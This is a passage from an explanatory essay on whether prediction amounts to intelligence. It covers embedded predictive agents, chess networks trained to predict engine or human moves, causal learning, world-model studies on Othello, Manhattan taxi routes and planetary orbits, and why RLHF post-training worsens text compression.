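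Self-AIXI is probably the best case for the view that most of what an agent does is predict. But it still needs a reward for comparing actions, a rule for taking the best one, and some way of exploring.

### Predicting yourself as part of the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines them. Its agents use a single mixture over possible universes, each containing the agent and its environment, to predict actions and observations together. The paper presents this as a better model of current AI agents, in which one network predicts both. A simple version chooses actions as Self-AIXI does, by comparing predicted rewards.

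An embedded agent differs mainly in treating its own actions as evidence about the rest of the world, which Ortega and colleagues warned against. The paper defends this with the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats its action as an intervention will defect, because defecting earns more points whatever the copy does. An embedded agent that thinks its copy is 90% likely to make the same choice expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

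The two papers disagree less than it seems, because whether your own action is evidence depends on what produced it. The model in front of the boxes chose at random, so its choice had no connection with the prize, and treating the choice as evidence was a mistake. The twins run the same program, so one twin's choice is evidence about the other's.

An embedded agent can also learn which case it is in. Suppose it starts out assigning a 90% chance that whoever opens a box knows where the prize is and a 10% chance that they are guessing. It then expects a prize with 95% probability. The first time it sees a frog instead of a prize, it rules out that the chooser always knows, and from then on it expects a prize half the time. More generally, the paper proves that the agent's predictions converge on the truth if its mixture gives some weight to the universe it is actually in.

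Compression also matters here because a universe with two copies of an agent has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents of the same complexity. The description needs to include the agent's program only once. A mixture that favours short descriptions will therefore give extra weight to the possibility that other agents resemble the predictor. This is useful if they are similar but could otherwise be a serious mistake.

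Solomonoff's convergence guarantee doesn't apply to such an agent. His mixture covers only sources that some program can describe, and no program can reproduce the behavior of an agent that plans perfectly with it. The agent's own universe is therefore missing from the mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites work by Cole Wyeth and Hutter showing that such an agent can fail to learn certain sequences of its own actions and observations. To restore the guarantee, the paper constructs a new kind of universal predictor for universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor.

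## How well can a model play chess when it is trained only to predict?

Chess is a good test of how much skilled action can come from prediction. The rules are fixed, huge numbers of games are recorded, and a rating measures how well a program plays rather than how well it predicts. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% (a draw counts as half a win), and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. But ratings earned against different groups of opponents aren't directly comparable.

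### Predicting an engine's judgement

Chess engines such as Stockfish choose moves by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024; earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move in about 530 million positions. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

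The researchers then trained transformers to predict one of three things:

- the move that Stockfish thought best
- the value of a position, meaning Stockfish's estimate of the chance that the player to move will win
- the value of a move, meaning the same estimate for a particular legal move

For the two kinds of value, the network gives a probability to each of 128 equal parts of the range from 0% to 100%. Training scores these probabilities with a smoothed version of log loss. To play, a simple program uses the network to estimate the value of every legal move and picks the move with the highest value. That rule supplies the goal, as choosing the maximum does in AIXI. A network that predicts the best move doesn't need the rule, but only because Stockfish, which is built to win, chose the moves it was trained to predict.

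The largest network had 270 million parameters and predicted the values of moves. In blitz (fast) games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale, that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional blunders more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, pointing out that online ratings run well above those from face-to-face play and that nobody has tested the networks in long games.

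Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs and tested each one on 10,000 puzzles. They counted a puzzle as solved only if the program found every move in the solution. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 9-million-parameter network | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
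| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Memorisation can't explain the puzzle scores, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. But the best DeepMind network was rated 412 Elo points below the engine it learned from, so its expected score in 100 games against that engine would be about 9.

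### What helped, and what went wrong

In smaller experiments, Ruoss and colleagues compared the three targets. Networks trained on the same million games solved 83.3% of puzzles when they predicted the values of moves, 77.5% when they predicted the values of positions, and 65.7% when they predicted the best move. Part of the difference came from the amount of data, since a position with 30 legal moves provides 30 move values but only one position value. With 40 million examples each, the two value networks were about equally strong, and both were still roughly 250 points ahead of the best-move network.

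The researchers' main explanation is that a best-move label leaves out most of what Stockfish found, such as whether the second-best move was almost as good or would have lost the queen. In a position with 30 legal moves, the label can carry at most 4.9 bits, while a value sorted into one of 128 bins can carry up to 7.

Larger networks did better if they had enough data, but overfitted when trained on only 10,000 games. Sixteen layers worked better than two, but 32 worked no better than 16. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to compute each label made almost no difference to the puzzle score.

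The network also received only the current board, not the earlier moves, so it couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. In overwhelmingly winning positions, several moves might fall in the top part of the scale, and the network could switch between plans without ever finishing the game. To fix this, the team let Stockfish choose among the top five moves once all of them had a predicted value above 99%. The rating of 2,895 therefore includes a little help from search, but only in games that were nearly won.

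Unfamiliar positions were a more serious problem. Fischer random chess keeps the rules for moving the pieces but shuffles their starting places. The 9-million-parameter network's rating against programs fell from 2,054 in ordinary chess to 1,539 in Fischer random. Chollet would see this as a sign that much of its skill was specific to the positions people usually reach.

### Stronger networks since 2024

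Leela's network was already ahead of DeepMind's in the 2024 tournament, and better networks followed. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) describes one with 191 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and learns which squares are connected in a given position. It learned from games that Leela had played against itself, searching about 600 positions before each move. The network was trained to predict what share of the search went to each possible move, and who won the game.

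This network had a rating of 2,374 when it played the move to which it assigned the highest probability. The same scale sets DeepMind's largest network at 2,299, and this network needed less than a fiftieth of that network's computation. The rating rose to 2,466 when the program tried each legal move and picked the one that led to the position with the best predicted value. This is the strongest of these results without a tree search, although trying every move is itself a search one move deep.

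Miłosz and colleagues then trained a released Leela network of this type further by having it play itself without search and rewarding it for winning. The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8.

The ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026), an October paper on another chess transformer, rates DeepMind's largest network at 2,505 against Stockfish and the 136-million-parameter version higher, at 2,584.

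Search still adds far more than any of these improvements. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one network was rated 1,658 when it played its first choice and 3,251 when it guided a search with 100,000 steps per move. Its log loss was the same in both cases because the network did not change. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish and Leela, using search, were rated 3,652 and 3,444 on a leading list of chess programs in April 2026.

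### The planning behind the labels

DeepMind's network plays well, but it relies on planning that took place before training instead of during the game. Each label summarised a search in which Stockfish had examined many possible continuations. Ruoss and colleagues call this amortised planning, because the network reuses the results of work that the engine did once. The network has to generalise those results to new positions, which is much harder than looking them up. Ruoss and colleagues also say that the method needs a strong engine and is unlikely to do much better than that engine.

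Imitating a player that searches is also an imperfect way to learn to play without searching. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the training games came from a player that searches, and that a network playing without search makes more mistakes, so it reaches positions the stronger player would have avoided. Its training may have included few positions like these.

When they trained the Leela network on puzzle solutions instead, it predicted the right moves in 96.8% of new puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its rating in whole games fell by 258 points. A prediction score depends on the positions used to measure it, and in a game the player's own moves help determine which positions it will face.

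### Looking ahead inside the network

A network without an external search might still do some planning internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such planning in a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps separate internal values for each square of the board, so they could test which squares held information that mattered.

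In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's pawn captures it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player who looks ahead has to consider the rook move before choosing the knight move.

The researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They ran Leela on both boards, then used a technique called activation patching, in which they reran it on the original board but replaced one square's values at one layer with those from the altered board. If this made Leela much less likely to choose the right move, the original values must have held information it needed. To find changes that shallow pattern-matching would miss, they chose ones that affected Leela's answer much more than a weaker network's.

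They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of all other moves combined. In layer 10, changing the values for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The square where the boards differ and the destination of White's first move should matter anyway. Among the remaining 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

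Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often passed information from the square of the later move to that of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier given the network's internal values identified White's second move 92% of the time.

This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce some look-ahead. But the researchers chose puzzles where they expected to find it. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela could solve and a weaker network couldn't. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

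*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* disputes their conclusion and treats the question as central to whether language models can reach human ability without new algorithmic breakthroughs. Later work suggests that a network can find a move internally without playing it. According to Miłosz and colleagues, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that a Leela network often identified the winning move in its middle layers, but the last layer favored a safer one.

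The look-ahead also seems limited. In Miłosz and colleagues' tests, the Leela network solved 99.9% of puzzles with checkmate in one move, 92.6% with checkmate in three and 58.0% with checkmate in five. Unlike a search, a network with a fixed number of layers can't spend longer on a harder position.

### Predicting people and beating them

Other networks learn from human moves, without engine evaluations. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 correctly predicts the player's move in 57.1% of positions from blitz games. It takes both players' ratings as input, so a user can request a strong player's move, much as one requests a high reward with return conditioning. *CHSM8* places Maia-3 in a group of networks that, without search, rate between about 2,230 and 2,580 against Stockfish.

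*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) tested whether a network trained to predict human chess moves can play better than the people whose games it learned from. The networks had 50 million parameters and learned from Lichess games written as plain text, with no board and no statement of the rules. One network learned only from games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500.

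The result depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks from the predicted moves. At temperature 1, it picks each move with the probability the network gives it. Lower temperatures favour the most likely moves, and near zero the program almost always plays the top one. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached ratings of around 1,500, well above any player in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

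Suppose three players each choose between a good move and a bad one, and each independently picks the good move 60% of the time. A majority picks the good move if all three do (0.6³ = 21.6%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%), for a total of 64.8%. Adding more such players would bring this closer to 100%. A network trained on many of their games learns that the good move is more common, and near temperature zero it plays that move every time.

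| What the players do | One player | Vote of three | Network, temperature 1 | Network, near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Err independently, 60% right in every position | 60% | 64.8% | 60% | 100% |
| All right in the same 60% of positions, all wrong in the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share a misconception, 40% right in every position | 40% | 35.2% | 40% | 0% |

Averaging removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but it can't remove mistakes that everyone makes, and it makes common misconceptions worse. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the third network's result. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes extra random errors, but a 1,500 player doesn't resemble a 2,000 player who makes extra random errors. In common positions, the moves in the training data did vary less as the rating limit rose.

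They also prove that, in their simplified setting, a perfect predictor at temperature 1 can't beat the best player it learned from. It performs at the average level of its training players, so players who are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time produce a network that is right 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature improves its play but makes it worse at predicting what people do. In the first row of the table, the true probabilities give a log loss of 0.97 bits per move, whereas assigning 99% to the good move would give 2.67 bits.

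Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where a weak player might otherwise make a decisive mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Where the skill first comes from

Chess gives defenders of prediction considerable support. With fixed rules and plenty of expert labels, a network trained to predict can beat nearly everyone using only a one-line rule for choosing moves. It can handle new positions, learn some look-ahead, and even outplay the people in its training data if those people make different mistakes.

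Critics can reply that a person or program had to play well first. The people on Lichess were trying to win, and Stockfish used search. Leela and AlphaZero show how this skill can arise without human games. The network suggests moves, a search uses the rules to examine where they lead, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices and the game results. A better network makes the next round of search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. Prediction preserves what each round has learned, but the improvement comes from the search and the game results.

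A reward can also improve a network without a search, as Miłosz and colleagues showed with self-play, but only if the network tries the better move. In 71% of the positions their original network got wrong, the right move was its second choice, and further training corrected 29% of these. Neither of their two best training methods corrected any of the 390 positions in which the network had given the right move a probability below 5%.

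## Do trained predictors learn how the world works?

The rules of chess determine what every move does to the board. Outside games, records often show which things happen together but not which causes which, so a system could predict such records perfectly and still be wrong about what an action would do.

### The same statistics from opposite causes

Suppose a survey finds that 40% of people both sleep badly and are anxious, 40% have neither problem, 10% only sleep badly, and 10% are only anxious. Perhaps half of all people sleep badly for reasons unrelated to anxiety, and bad sleep raises their chance of anxiety from 20% to 80%. Or perhaps half are anxious for reasons unrelated to sleep, and anxiety raises their chance of sleeping badly from 20% to 80%. Either explanation would produce the same survey results.

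| | If bad sleep causes anxiety | If anxiety causes bad sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious, among people who happen to sleep well | 20% | 20% |
| Anxious, after a pill makes everyone sleep well | 20% | 50% |
| Sleeping badly, after therapy ends everyone's anxiety | 50% | 20% |

The lowest possible log loss on the survey is 1.72 bits per person whichever explanation is true. A predictor that reached it would have nothing more to learn from the survey, but it couldn't determine whether the pill would reduce anxiety. The figures could also be the same if stress caused both problems, and then treating one would do nothing for the other.

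The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into seeing, doing and imagining, where imagining means asking what would have happened otherwise. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that answers about doing settle questions about seeing, because observation is an intervention that changes nothing. Answers about seeing don't generally settle questions about doing. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) credits the formal result, the causal hierarchy theorem, to a 2022 chapter by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues. As *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) explains, more data of the same kind won't solve this problem, but assumptions about the causes can. For example, if a survey recorded bad sleep on Monday and anxiety on Tuesday, Tuesday's anxiety couldn't have caused Monday's bad sleep, although stress could still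 have caused both.

### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

Pearl concluded that systems that learn from statistics can't reason about actions or experiments, whatever objective they optimise. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues reply that a passive learner's data need not be purely observational. Someone who reads a scientific paper, for example, gets experimental results without running the experiment.

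Suppose a predictor's training text includes trials in which researchers gave the sleeping pill to people chosen at random, and 20% of them were anxious afterwards. A predictor that assigns anxiety a probability of 20% encodes these results in an average of 0.72 bits per person, while one that assigns 50% uses 1 bit. The correct causal explanation now gives a lower log loss, by about 28 bits per 100 people.

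Lampinen and colleagues focused on whether a passive learner could pick up a method of experimenting that works on new problems. Their main experiment used five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in each episode. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed the effects on the others. It then had to make one variable as high as possible, and used these results to choose the best intervention. A network learned to predict the expert's actions from records of many episodes, without acting itself. D never affected E in those records, even indirectly.

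In the tests, the network could act, and D now strongly influenced E. The network copied the expert's way of experimenting, discovered the new link and got nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best ones than those of several simpler rules, including rules that used only correlations. A follow-up confirmed that the network couldn't succeed without intervening during the test. With ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five marked as relevant, even in combinations absent from the records.

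The researchers also tested Chinchilla, which had no training beyond text prediction. In each of their puzzles, a hidden rule rewards the player for picking the object that is unique in one particular feature, which may be colour, shape or texture. The player can change an object's features and see which choices earn a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could solve puzzles that depended on the third, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

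These results don't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because passive training gave the learner only a method, which it used to get the missing causal information from its own experiments. But the setting was favourable. The expert had no information that the learner lacked, so copying it didn't cause the delusion Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model mistakes its own action for evidence. The causal systems were also small and contained no loops. The researchers expect learners that practise actively to be more robust in general.

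### What an adaptable agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can make good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to that environment.

The sleep example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly guessing whether a person is anxious, without any information about that person. It knows that with probability p a drug will make the person anxious for certain, and that otherwise a pill will make them sleep well. If x is the chance of anxiety after the sleeping pill, the total chance of anxiety is

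p + (1 − p)x.

The agent should guess "anxious" when p + (1 − p)x is above 1/2. If it changes its guess at p = 0.375, x must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. If sleep had no effect on anxiety, x would be 0.5, and the agent should guess "anxious" as soon as p was above zero. An observer can therefore vary p and work out the effect of sleep from the agent's guesses. Richens and Everitt recover the whole network of causes that affect the agent's reward by doing this with many combinations of changes.

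We can recover an approximate model from an imperfect agent. If its guesses lose up to 0.02 points on average, we can infer from where it changes its guess that x is between about 0.18 and 0.22. Richens and Everitt prove that when the agent's losses are small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to them, although weak causal links may go undetected.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

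- The agent does well under every mixture of a large class of changes, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value.
- Its decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that its reward depends on. This covers a doctor who makes a diagnosis but not one who treats the patient.
- At least one possible change to the environment would alter the best decision.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes how much the reward varies but never its average.

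Researchers have tried to relax these assumptions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that claims the same result for agents whose decisions do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and David Abel, makes a related argument that agents able to achieve many different goals must have learned a predictive model of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this argument to settings with hidden information and randomness.

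These theorems show that competent action implies a model. They don't show that a system with a low log loss has a causal model or will act well. The survey predictor in the example has the lowest possible loss, but it could still guess wrongly once people start taking the pill. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to work out good decisions, but only for someone who has a goal and can do the calculation.

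A prediction can count as a decision in the theorem, so a predictor that remained accurate after every change the theorem covers would need a causal model. This supports the view that intelligence requires good prediction, if "good" means accurate under changed conditions rather than on more data from the same source.

### A board inside a move predictor

A theorem about ideal prediction doesn't determine what training produces, so researchers have looked inside networks whose "world" is simple enough to check. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Each move places a disc on one of 60 squares and flips the opponent's discs that it traps. The transcripts list only the squares played, so predicting legal moves requires tracking the flips.

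Othello-GPT had no access to the rules or the board. Most studies of it use a version trained on random legal moves, so there was no strategy to imitate. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), its predicted moves were legal 99.99% of the time, and 99.98% of the time when researchers withheld a quarter of the game's possible continuations from training, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. Classifiers could also read the state of the board from the network's internal values. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that simple classifiers can do this because the network represents the board in a linear form. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the study with seven language models and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy,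 without labelled examples.

But a network can represent the board without using it to learn a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained networks on 100 examples. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same board. Across many tests, its labels for different boards should not always match. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for telling boards apart. An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves gave the network no advantage on either measure.

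The researchers suggest that the networks group boards that have the same legal next moves. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Log loss most directly rewards getting the legal next moves right, although two boards with the same legal moves now may allow different moves later.

### Finding a way through Manhattan

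Predicting the next legal move in a game almost perfectly can require very little knowledge of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, choosing any column that isn't full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 keeps no record of the game, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

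They also prove that a model has recovered all the rules and states of such a system if it is exactly right about which next moves are possible after every valid sequence. The grid example shows that a model can be nearly right about those moves without recovering nearly all the rules and states. This weakens any argument that applies a result about perfect predictors to real ones.

Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on taxi routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. One set of routes followed the shortest paths, another followed the shortest paths after small random changes to the streets' lengths, and a third consisted of random walks.

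All three networks predicted legal turns almost 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, and 74% of its routes were valid even when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns.

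In another test, the researchers gave each network two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, but the networks often accepted a continuation after one and rejected it after the other. When the researchers drew a map from the random-walk network's routes, it included streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much better. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

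Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by examining the internal values of the same random-walk network. From these values, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they edited the values to change the taxi's position to another intersection one move from the destination. The average probability of the newly correct move rose from 10% to 57%. In another test, they recovered the next intersection for 89% of legal moves.

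According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map but sometimes gets the taxi's position wrong. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so a weak signal for the true position can lead it to act as if the taxi were somewhere else. The 2024 map-drawing test made such errors more likely because the starting point and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. This would also explain why random errors produced a better map, since the network's errors come from confusing particular places. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

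The same methods found much poorer maps in the other two networks. The table uses Beckmann and colleagues' measurements, including a harder detour test that usually forces the turn to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Agreement after two routes to the same place (1 is perfect) | Success with forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|
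| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 0.10 | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 17.1% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 0.52 | 63.1% |

Beckmann and colleagues therefore refute the claim that the random-walk network lacked a map, but their results support the broader warning that a network can predict accurately with a poor map. The random-walk network probably learned a better map because of the routes it was trained on. Shortest paths rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, while random walks explore more widely. The random-walk network also had more training data. Network size alone can't explain its map, because a network with only 384 internal values per layer learned an equally good one from random walks, while a network with 1,600 failed to do so from the altered shortest paths.

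A network's depth and training method matter too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that deeper networks did much better on the taxi task. It also proposed training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, this increased the share of street connections they could recover, from 82% to 95%, but success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

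They also found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, much like the Othello boards. But here the grouping was useful, because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. During training, the network learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell intersections apart. Grouping situations by their next moves may therefore be a stage in learning a fuller model rather than a substitute for one.

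The 2024 study also tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, and the taxi results show that a system can give inconsistent answers because it fails to use a good internal model.

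### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would learn the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the planets' coordinates. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For the planets in our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They next trained it on thousands of simulated systems and searched for formulas that matched its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)),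 which doesn't depend on distance. A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network couldn't have learned that mass from the coordinates. The researchers therefore provided two correct forces from each test system, so that only distance changed. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again got a formula unlike Newton's.

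In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trace part of the failure to how the network received the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 segments and given each segment its own token. The tokens didn't indicate that segment 3,500 was next to 3,501, and the network learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

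They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

If the sun's pull is known, two of a planet's positions are enough to predict the next, but a network given only two must in effect calculate the acceleration. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could recover the force and the ellipse's dimensions from the network's internal values.

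| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

Liu and colleagues' result shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to calculate force, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The force was present in the network's values, but the study didn't show that the network would use it on a new task. The simulated suns also all had the same strength. In Vafa and colleagues' study the suns' masses varied, and two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly a particular sun pulls.

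The comparison is also a problem for the idea that lower loss leads to deeper laws, because the network that fitted ellipses predicted better. Its method was less sensitive to noise, and ellipses describe undisturbed orbits well. But if a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit, a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would still be using points from the old orbit, while one that calculates force would need only two positions from the new one. Liu and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar cases require a model of the underlying mechanism, but they didn't test this. Log loss would reward the more adaptable method only if the training data included collisions or other disturbances.

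## Why post-trained language models predict text worse and perform better

A language model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers therefore add post-training, in which the model learns from examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and from rewards (reinforcement learning). This makes the model far more useful but often worse at predicting ordinary text, which is a problem for the view that compression measures intelligence.

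### Earning reward without moving too far

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which of two replies people prefer, and its scores become the language model's reward. If reward were all that counted, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the rewards captured people's preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to maximise

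average reward − β · KL(new, old).

KL(P, Q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities P are from the probabilities Q. It is the sum of P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over every possible reply x, and it is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how much reward the model must gain to offset a move away from its original probabilities.

To find the best new model, define a target distribution

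target(x) = old(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward for reply x and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x) = β · ln(Z · target(x)/old(x)). If you substitute this into the objective, the old probabilities cancel and leave

β · ln Z − β · KL(new, target).

The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the second is highest when the divergence is zero, so the best new model is the target itself. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of this proof.

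So the ideal post-trained model multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Two replies with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, and a reply that had zero probability still has zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Real training only approximates this update. The same paper notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

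### What a helpful reply costs in bits

Suppose a pretrained model gives an unhelpful reply with probability 0.8 and a helpful one with probability 0.2, which matches how often each occurs in ordinary text. The reward is 1 for the helpful reply and 0 for the other, and β is 0.25. The helpful reply's probability gets multiplied by exp(4), or about 54.6, so its share becomes

0.2 × 54.6 / (0.2 × 54.6 + 0.8) ≈ 0.93.

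A model that is always helpful would get more reward, but the penalty would outweigh the gain. Its objective would be 0.598, compared with 0.615 for this model.

The unhelpful reply still occurs 80% of the time in ordinary text. The new model gives it a probability of 0.068, so encoding it takes 3.87 bits instead of 0.32.

| | Probability of helpful reply | Average bits to encode a reply from ordinary text |
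|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 20% | 0.72 |
| β = 1 | 40% | 0.86 |
| β = 0.25 | 93% | 3.12 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.98% | 9.94 |

The code length has to rise, because for text drawn from the old distribution,

average code length under the new model = average under the old model + KL(old, new),

with the divergence measured in bits. Here it is 2.40 bits, the difference between 3.12 and 0.72. The penalty in training uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(new, old), which is only 1.83 bits. It discourages replies that the old model rarely gave, whereas code length suffers when the new model neglects replies that the old one often gave.

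Critics of the compression view can strengthen the example by reversing the reward. If the unhelpful reply earned the reward of 1, its probability would rise to 99.5%, and encoding ordinary text with the resulting model would take 1.56 bits per reply. That model would be useless, but it would compress ordinary text better than the model trained to give the helpful reply.

However, the result assumes that the old model's probabilities are exactly right for the text. This is never true of a real model, so post-training can sometimes improve prediction. *RLP* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for writing out reasoning that helps it predict the next token of a real document. The model's log loss fell, even on ordinary Wikipedia text. Whether reinforcement learning damages prediction therefore depends partly on what it rewards.

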